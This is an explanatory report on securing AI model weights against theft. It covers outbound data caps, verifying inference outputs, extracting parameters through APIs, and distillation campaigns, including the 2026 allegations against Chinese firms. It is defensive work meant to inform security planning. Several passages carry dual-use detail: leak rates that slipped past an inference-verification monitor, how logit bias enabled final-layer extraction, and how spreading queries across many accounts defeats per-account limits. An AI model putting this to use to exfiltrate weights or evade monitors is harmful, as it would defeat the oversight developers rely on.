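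Bits per parameter is a more useful measure for defenders than a compression ratio, because the ratio depends on how the developer originally stored the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte each. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the result for the small model, it would take up 144 GB, which is close to RAND's tenfold discount. At a tenth of a bit, the untested extreme, it would take up 12.5 GB. Sending out that much data would take about a week under a limit of 50 GB a month, but 15 months under an annual limit of 1% of the original 1 TB.

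Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal the weights from a service like GPT-4's, assuming a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. They assume the attacker already controls the server and can use a small part of the data sent to users. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, their figures imply about 16 years for the full model and about six months for a copy 1/32 the size. If each user also receives one image a day, the full model would take about four months and the smaller copy about four days.

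They assumed the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. In the text-only case, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is then about 0.2% for the full model and 83% for the compressed copy. If the defender's daily chance were 1%, the 83% would fall to about 15%, so better monitoring can offset much of the advantage that compression gives the attacker. Their calculation doesn't account for the fact that an attacker who moves data faster should be easier to notice, which would help the defender.

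Images force the developer to set a higher cap on outbound data, and video would raise it so far that it would hardly slow a thief. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from those that assemble the final output for users, so that the cap around the weights only has to allow for the language model's own output.

They tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves:

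- Extra training to make a model harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- Changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken on different days. Redwood Research had also suggested this. In the tests an attacker could undo it for a single layer of the model, but recovering the whole model was much harder.
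- A forensic watermark is a hidden code in the weights that records when and where the copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the code was still readable without errors after a round of further training.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most attractive of the three because it is cheap and effective, although they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. It can show the developer which server leaked the weights, but it can't prevent a theft or recall a stolen copy.

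### Serving customers through a capped line

An outbound limit of 10 or 50 GB a year may suit a research team, but a public service needs far more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model whose provider sends out about 1 TB of text a day. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let an attacker send out the whole model in about a day.

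Public figures suggest that this is the right order of magnitude. OpenAI's API processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and Google processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. Neither figure separates prompts from answers. If a tenth of the tokens were answers, at two bytes each, OpenAI's API sent out about 1.7 TB a day and Google nearly 7 TB. Both volumes have probably grown a lot since. Greenblatt's hope that a model's lifetime output would stay in the range of its size now looks optimistic, at least for models that serve the public. However, the totals cover many models, and he had expected smaller, heavily used ones to be harder to protect in this way.

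A provider that sends out 1 TB a day sends 365 TB a year, 7,300 times what RAND's example limit of 5% would allow for a 1 TB model. RAND allows several protected copies, each with its own limit, but no developer would run thousands of them to stay under the cap.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits, perhaps because they had different systems in mind. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would barely restrict legitimate use. Others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and wouldn't work anyway. RAND doesn't say which systems each group was considering, but the first view fits a research server with a few dozen users, and the second fits a server that answers millions of customers.

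The one-day figure is too pessimistic for a large provider, which serves its customers from many data centres. If ten sites share the traffic equally, each needs a cap of only 100 GB a day, and an attacker who has broken into one of them needs ten days to move 1 TB. An attacker who controls all ten sites still needs only one day, because each site holds a full copy of the weights and could leak a different tenth of it.

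An attacker who used the line's full capacity would leave no room for real answers, so customers would face a total outage for a day and someone would certainly investigate. The amount an attacker can take unnoticed depends on how much spare capacity the developer keeps for busy hours and how much data the attacker can hide in genuine answers.

Rinberg and colleagues sort leaks by speed. The fastest finish before anyone can respond. Others take days or weeks, which gives the security team time to act. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value, but they still matter if the developer mainly fears misuse. A cap on outbound data mainly rules out the fastest leaks.

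Developers can lower the cap if they send out less data. Greenblatt suggested keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre and moving researchers' own servers there too. He also proposed compressing answers using a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, on both sides of the cap. He thought hundredfold compression was plausible but called himself "radically uncertain". That would reduce 1 TB a day to 10 GB, so an attacker would need ten days to send out a 100 GB copy of the weights, even with the entire daily allowance.

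### Checking that answers come from the model

A cap limits how much data leaves, regardless of its content. Rinberg and colleagues add a check on the content to catch an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A model uses random numbers to pick each token from the probabilities it calculates. If those numbers come from a recorded starting value, or seed, the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer. A separate, trusted server can then repeat the calculation and flag tokens that the model wouldn't have chosen.

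In practice, honest runs differ slightly, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to stay within this natural variation, which limits how much stolen data each answer can carry. Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept the possible leak below 0.5% of the information in the outgoing text. This slows a theft at least 200-fold, so the one-day theft in their example would take more than 200 days. They state the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

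The 200 days, however, is the time needed to move the full 1 TB. At 0.5% of that a day, or 5 GB, an attacker could move a 100 GB copy in 20 days, but only by using every answer the provider sent. An attacker who could use only 1% of the answers would need more than five years to move the same copy.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can examine all the tokens in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generation typically uses hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking, and the gap grows for long texts. A provider can also check only a random sample of its messages. A provider that sends 1 TB a day at 2 KB per message sends about 500 million messages daily. If an attacker had tampered with 1% of them, a sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 altered ones.

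The guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the trusted server or the logs, the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as a side channel or physical access. The trusted server needs the weights to repeat the calculation, so the developer has one more copy to protect.

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left each developer to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) showed how much that decision matters by testing, on four open models, a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.) Within 250 answers, the rule raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of honest streams. It also missed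 every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed. The second paper introduced this rule, so the rule's failure doesn't affect the 200-fold bound.

Their replacement first measures how often honest answers deviate and then adds up evidence over many answers. They designed it to keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less, however long it runs, provided the traffic stays like the calibration traffic. In tests, it raised no false alarms and caught every simulated attack without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

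The results were less consistent against attackers who know the seed and leak very slowly. The monitor caught every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits. Honest runs of that model vary more, which makes leaks harder to detect.

The undetected leak of 0.030 bits per token is about 0.2% of the two bytes that a token takes up, which is within the earlier bound of 0.5%. At 1 TB of answers a day, about 1.9 GB would leak daily, and a 100 GB copy of the weights would take nearly two months. A monitor that ran for longer might catch some of these leaks, but the tests don't show whether it would. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that such slow leaks could still carry out small secrets. An encryption key, for example, would need only a few thousand tokens.

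### Which attackers a cap stops

A planner can compare how long a theft would take under a cap with the time RAND allows each tier for an operation. If total outbound data is limited to 5% of the model's size a year, a 100 GB copy of a 1 TB model takes two years to move. That exceeds the one year allowed for OC4 but is feasible for OC5. At 1% a year it takes ten years, probably too long even for OC5. At 50 GB a month it takes two months, and a crime syndicate could wait that long if nobody noticed.

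A model that serves the public is much more exposed. At 1 TB a day, 100 GB can leave in under two and a half hours. An attacker who already controls the servers and doesn't mind being noticed could finish before a security team had met, so a cap at this level would not stop any tier by itself. The cap would also need an automatic cut-off that closes the connection as soon as the output checks raise an alarm. Attackers who want to stay hidden would then be limited to the slow leaks, and the outcome would depend on whether the developer finds them within weeks or months.

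These times hold only if the cap covers every copy of the weights. An attacker could bypass it completely through a backup or test server that it doesn't cover. The cap also has to withstand attackers at the tier being considered, which from OC4 upwards means enforcing it in hardware.

Some attackers don't need the weight file. They can distil the model from answers that the cap on outbound data has to let through. Redwood Research pointed out that they can also run the model secretly on the developer's own hacked machines. Greenblatt thought this secret use considerably less bad than losing the weights, and expected that a developer could eventually detect it.

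A tight cap makes physical theft more attractive to attackers who want the file itself. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so the size of the weights doesn't protect them from someone who can reach the machines. The draft SL5 standard creates some new opportunities for theft because it requires large transfers to travel on physical media, although in encrypted form. Physical theft is not limited to states, since OC3 includes insiders. If a developer caps its network traffic but lets one person carry a drive out of the server room, an OC3 attacker can still steal the weights.

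## Checking what a model's answers reveal about its parameters

An attacker without direct access to the servers can still learn something about the weights from the model's answers. The model calculates each answer from its weights, so each answer rules out some possible weight values. Unlike distillation, model extraction uses this information to recover the parameters themselves.

A few answers can reveal every parameter of a very simple model. Suppose a bank's model uses ten facts about a customer to estimate the chance that they will repay a loan. A basic model of this kind has eleven parameters, one for each fact plus a constant. If the service returns the exact probability, each answer gives one equation, and eleven suitable answers determine all the parameters.

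In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that extraction worked against commercial services. They trained small models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them with 650 to 4,013 queries, in at most 35 minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers also copied models that return only a label, without a probability. This took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

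### Why a large model is harder

A large language model has far more unknowns. A trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an attacker who sees only text would need at least 470 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $2.4 million at half a cent per thousand, which is within RAND's $10 million budget for OC4. Real text is fairly predictable, so each token carries much less information and the true minimum is higher. Still, the amount of data alone doesn't put extraction out of a state's reach.

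The greater obstacle is working backwards from the answers to the parameters. Each parameter in the bank's model has a simple effect of its own, but a language model passes its input through dozens of layers with non-linear steps, so the effect of one parameter depends on many others. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the full set of parameters of a leading model from its answers.

Different sets of parameters can also produce exactly the same behaviour. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves this for multi-head attention, the part of a model that relates the tokens of a text to one another. So an attacker cannot always tell which set the developer has, but this gives the developer little protection, because any equivalent set would work as well as the original.

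### One layer for less than $20

The last step of a language model is much simpler than the rest. Earlier layers reduce the text to a list of a few thousand numbers, whose length is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Because perhaps 100,000 scores come from only a few thousand numbers, the scores follow a pattern that depends on the width and the final layer's weights.

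*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this pattern to extract parameters from deployed language models for the first time. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
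| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer only for ada and babbage, to keep the other three models' weights secure. The recovered layers matched the real ones almost exactly, apart from a change of coordinates that the method could not determine. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). Since two teams found the weakness at about the same time, criminals or states could probably have found it too.

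The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama-3-70B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, it holds about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. A thief could not run the model with the final layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. They also saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because everything before the final layer is non-linear.

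Older methods for recovering whole networks don't fill this gap. Carlini and colleagues explain that these methods require tiny changes to the input, which are impractical when a model accepts only tokens. The methods also cannot handle several standard components of language models, and they had worked only on networks orders of magnitude smaller.

### How providers changed their interfaces

The method relied on two settings that providers offered to developers. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the extraction harder or more expensive.

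Later descriptions of the interfaces conflict. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was the only major provider still giving access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) puts the usual maximum at 20 probabilities per token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model picked and no longer offer logit bias. The settings may well differ between models and change often, so a planner should check every model the developer still serves, including old ones.

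### What researchers have recovered since

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues examined how an attacker could determine most of what the 2024 method left unknown about the final layer, and what that would require. At OpenAI's prices that September, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model the size of Llama-3-70B, if its queries cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo's. The attacker would then have to run a calculation that takes 64 times as long each time the model's width doubles. Extrapolating from tests on 64 processors, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warned against relying on the exact figure. A faster algorithm could shorten it, since the problem isn't hard in the way that protects encrypted messages.

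Other researchers have recovered information from deeper in the network, but only with access that no ordinary customer has. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used 8,193 queries to recover much of the structure of one internal component in small image-recognition models. When they replaced the component with a substitute they had built, the model gave the same answer as before more than 92% of the time. They could feed any numbers directly into the component and read its raw output. A developer that splits a model between its own machines and a partner's might expose a component this way, so it should protect the numbers that pass between the parts.

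In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models repeat dozens of times. They had built the block for the experiment, with about a million parameters, a millionth as many as a trillion-parameter model. They could choose its input numbers freely and see all the numbers in its final output, whereas customers of a chat service send and receive words. Their method also worked with the low-precision arithmetic that commercial models use, so rounding is not a dependable defence.

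Zheng and colleagues also describe another team's method, published in November 2026, that recovers several layers at once. That team tested it on small synthetic models, with very precise arithmetic and even fuller access to the outputs. For comparison, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites the recovery of a simpler type of network with 1.2 million parameters. Researchers have therefore recovered more than one layer, but not from a deployed language model.

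Researchers attacking today's restricted interfaces have published only estimates of a model's dimensions. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on 32 open models. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method needs over 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost about $1 million at half a cent per thousand tokens. Finding the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 to $800 in 2024, so the interface changes raised the price about a thousandfold and made the result less accurate.

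A model's size is hard to hide completely, because larger models can answer more questions about obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses such questions to estimate size and needs only the model's text answers. It puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 3 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.9 to 9.6 trillion. It puts Grok 3 and Grok 4 between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion, while Musk has said 3 trillion. Such estimates might interest a competitor, but they contain none of the weights.

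No published work has gone materially further against a deployed large model than the 2024 results. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of AI services and cites only the two 2024 papers for exact extraction from commercial language models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Carlini and colleagues tested only models for which they had permission, and someone who extracted a model in secret would have no reason to publish.

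### Why RAND's experts could disagree so widely

RAND's experts rated extraction everywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible, and the experiments suggest that both can be right, depending on how much of the model is recovered. The final layer was very easy to recover in early 2024, when doing so cost less than a restaurant meal, but no published method can feasibly recover all the weights. RAND noted that much depends on whether a portion of the weights would be useful to an attacker, and so far the final layer alone has not been.

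RAND also gave a historical reason for caution. Early mobile phones proved their identity to the network with an algorithm called COMP-128-1, which was meant to keep each phone's secret key hidden, but attackers could work out the key by using the algorithm repeatedly. Language models were not designed to resist this kind of attack. However, the number of weights in a leading model gives it some protection that a phone's tiny key lacked.

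### What each defence costs legitimate users

Removing logit bias is the most effective of the simple measures, because all the methods Carlini and colleagues developed depend on it. But customers then lose a tool for keeping answers to a required format or steering a model without retraining it. A provider can restore some of this control by letting customers ban chosen tokens, which doesn't help an attacker in the same way.

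Hiding token probabilities alone is less effective, because an attacker who can still use logit bias can recover the scores at about ten times the cost. A provider that wants to keep both features can forbid customers to use them in the same query, which has a similar effect. Hiding probabilities also removes a possible check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trusted third party could use token probabilities to verify which model produced an answer, for example in a lawsuit over a harmful answer.

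A provider can add noise to the probabilities instead, but this makes them less useful to everyone. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and noise greatly reduced what a fixed attack recovered, but an attacker who adapted to them did almost as well as before. Disguising the model's width affects users much less. Carlini and colleagues made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 without materially changing its predictions. This misleads an attacker about the model's size but leaves the real weights in use.

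RAND's benchmarks introduce per-credential rate limits at SL3, which slow down a single account. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries. At 10,000 queries per account per day, that would take one account 11 years, but 100 accounts only 40 days. A company that builds a product on the model may need far more than 10,000 queries a day, so the provider has to make exceptions for large customers, and an attacker can pose as one.

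Monitoring across accounts addresses that weakness. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic problem, because each query may look plausible and the suspicious pattern appears only over many requests. Volume alone is a poor signal, since the 200 billion tokens that Ellis and colleagues needed, spread over a month, would have been less than 0.1% of the traffic on OpenAI's API in October 2025. But their method repeats the same odd prompts many times, which a monitor could look for.

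The main drawback of monitoring for users is reduced privacy, since the provider has to keep and compare queries from different customers. Some honest customers will also look suspicious, particularly researchers who run the same test thousands of times. It is unclear how well monitoring works in practice. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers can often get around such detectors, and Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks.

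### Which tier can extract a model

In early 2024, an OC1 attacker, at least one who knew some machine learning, could recover a model's final layer, because the queries for the smaller models cost a few dollars. With today's restricted interfaces, even a rough estimate of a model's width costs about $1 million, the most that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Neither the final layer nor the width is an adequate substitute for the full weights, so extraction doesn't currently determine any developer's decisive tier.

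No published experiment shows that any tier can extract the full weights of a deployed large model. RAND's decision to give OC1 to OC3 its lowest score therefore still looks right if success means obtaining a useful share of the weights. Its higher scores for OC4 and OC5 are harder to justify from public evidence. They make sense only if they allow for secret methods, and that allowance is more reasonable for OC5 than for OC4.

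A planner can therefore treat full extraction as a possible OC5 threat and reconsider if someone recovers an internal layer of a trained language model through an ordinary interface. That could happen quickly because AI now helps with this research. Zheng and colleagues, for example, declare a "substantial AI contribution" to their paper. In the meantime, developers at every security level should restrict logit bias, since it once let an amateur extract a layer of a commercial model and most customers will not need it.

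## Detecting and limiting distillation through query access

An attacker who cannot recover a model's parameters may still be able to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. This requires only the answers that the developer already sells, so any defence has to apply to the developer's customers, nearly all of whom are honest.

### An ordinary training method

Distillation involves a teacher, usually a strong model, and a student, usually a smaller or weaker one. An engineer collects many prompts, records the teacher's answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student's weights never become a copy of the teacher's, and the two models can have different architectures.

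The student learns more from each answer when the engineer can see the probabilities behind the teacher's words. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "doctor", a 20% chance of being "nurse" and a 10% chance of being "surgeon". An engineer with all three numbers trains the student to minimise −(0.7 log q₁ + 0.2 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃), where the q's are the student's own probabilities for those words. This expression is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. An engineer who sees only that the teacher wrote "doctor" can minimise −log q₁, which carries no information about the alternatives. Developers who distil their own models have all the probabilities, while outsiders usually see only text and so need more of it.

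A teacher model can also help train a student without giving it anything to imitate. It can grade the student's attempts, with the grades serving as rewards for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), or it can write practice problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts both as distillation when a competitor does them covertly.

AI companies routinely distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Google sells distillation tools to its cloud customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

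### What makes a use of it illicit

Distillation becomes illicit when the teacher's owner forbids it, or when the distiller gets access by deception. Google's terms of service prohibit anyone from distilling Gemini without permission. Anthropic, citing national security, offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

A planner should treat breaches of the distillation rule and the regional rule separately, because different people commit them. A start-up in California might distil a model using its own name and credit card, and break only the rule against distillation. A student in Shanghai might use a reseller to get help with an essay, and break only the regional rule. The companies in the best-known cases allegedly broke both rules and used false accounts to hide it.

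Distillation that breaches terms of service may not be a crime. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes it as an open question whether a model's outputs qualify as trade secrets under US law. The law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the distillers allegedly used fraudulent credentials, but US courts would struggle to enforce it against someone in China. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaks terms of service.

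### When an imitation is good enough

Nevo and colleagues included distillation in RAND's list of attack vectors even though a successful attacker ends up with different weights from the original model's. Whether those weights are an adequate substitute depends on what the attacker wanted the originals for.

A competitor needs a model that customers will pay for, and it can be somewhat worse than the original if it is also cheaper. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only a model that has one particular ability and won't refuse to use it. But an attacker who wants to search a particular model for hidden flaws, or to predict exactly how it will behave in its owner's products, gets little from an imitation.

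Experiments show that narrow skills can transfer very cheaply. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected answers and reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models for 59,000 questions, then used the best 1,000 to train an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On a 30-question mathematics exam, the student's score rose from 8 to 17, partly because a setting made it reason for longer. The teacher scored 18. Renting the chips for that long costs well under $100, so even an amateur could afford it.

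*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation from DeepSeek's own R1 model with the main alternative, large-scale reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on the same mathematics exam after reinforcement learning alone. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which itself scored 79.8%. The distilled student lagged further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions, with 62% against 71.5%. A much smaller student, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 29% on the mathematics exam. Distillation can therefore save a developer a lot of work, but it can't compensate for a weak student model.

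Imitations can also look better than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident style but improved little on tasks that were rare in their training data. Today's open models give distillers a much stronger starting point, but a rival model's resemblance to the original in casual use is still weak evidence that it is as capable.

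None of these experiments reproduced a covert campaign against a leading model. The nearest public case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and which US agencies say it trained partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Fable costs $50. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A company that wants routine coding done at a third of the price may consider K3 an adequate substitute, but a government that wants the most capable model available would not.

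It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from distillation. Moonshot has its own researchers, chips and training data, and Just Security notes that the benefit of a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside. Nobody has published what K3 would have scored without the allegedly distilled data.

Anthropic's main security concern is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a student model learns to refuse only if its training includes refusals. But if the teacher model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the student has no explanation to copy. The student is more likely to acquire dangerous abilities through general skills such as programming, which is useful for both software development and hacking. Its developer can also choose whether to add new safeguards.

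### The reported campaigns

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all alleged distillation of their models in February 2026. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google did not name the culprit, but said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

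Google attributed distillation attempts, which it calls "model extraction", generally to private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. The people it caught were mostly not the ones security planners usually worry about, but Google can report only what it notices and can attribute, and a state could easily work through a company.

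OpenAI alleged in a letter to a US House committee on competition with China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security.

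Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table includes a rough estimate of what the answers would have cost, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and Fable's price of $50 per million tokens. The campaigns took place before Fable came out, so the real price per token was probably lower. Long prompts, which the estimate excludes, would have raised the cost.

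| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Rough cost of the answers | Lowest RAND budget that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | $7,500 | OC2 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | $170,000 | OC3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | $650,000 | OC3 |

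These volumes are small for a large AI service. The answers would total about 17 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what OpenAI's API processed in one day in October 2025. At two bytes per token they would fill 33 GB, and a provider that sends out 1 TB a day transmits that much in under an hour. A cap on outbound data therefore can't stop distillation. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so the campaigns were large enough to matter.

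The US government took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department ordered a worldwide warning the same week, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

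On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most specific official account so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and listed the models that each company had used.

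### Replies and objections

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge when the journal *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, telling the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages, which could have included text written by other companies' AI.

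China's government has rejected the accusations and defended distillation. In July, the Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that Chinese models had followed American ones after extremely short intervals and that some already led the world. The argument has some force, because a teacher model released a few weeks before its student can have contributed only to the last stages of training. But those stages can matter a great deal, and distillers can move fast. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

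The ministry replied to the advisory in September. According to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026), it called the allegations baseless in fact and law, and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also called the regional restrictions in American user agreements unfair terms imposed by dominant companies.

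American companies do use Chinese models this way. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to build on, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the allegations of deception.

Critics in the West also complain of inconsistency. The companies accusing others of distillation trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits over this from artists, authors and media organisations. A company that considers it fair to learn from other people's published work can't easily object when someone learns from its models' answers,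 though it can still object to fraudulent accounts. For a threat model, whether courts and allied governments will support the companies' complaint matters more than whether it is fair, and the lawsuits could make that support harder to win.

Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and information from partners, and that it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Most of the evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't check these claims. Anthropic also has a stake, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on the chips they want. The agencies' advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since it draws on industry disclosures and includes the same detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch.

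Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The original R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the list, but the stated period must be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to use and adapt.

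These errors make it hard to accept, on the agencies' word, that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. They don't show that the campaigns never happened, and three companies had independently reported similar behaviour. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the campaigns. A planner can reasonably treat large-scale covert distillation by companies as established, its contribution to their models as uncertain, and state control of it as unproven.

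### Looking for patterns across accounts

A single distillation query usually looks harmless because it might ask for a careful analysis of some data, as thousands of real customers do. Anthropic looks for the same kind of request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting one valuable skill. In the DeepSeek case, it also saw shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could produce.

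Limits on individual accounts are much less effective. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or fewer than seven a day if spread over 100 days. Many people have more exchanges than that with a chatbot. But Moonshot allegedly used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which is thousands per account. A strict limit might have slowed Moonshot, but a distiller can respond by adding accounts.

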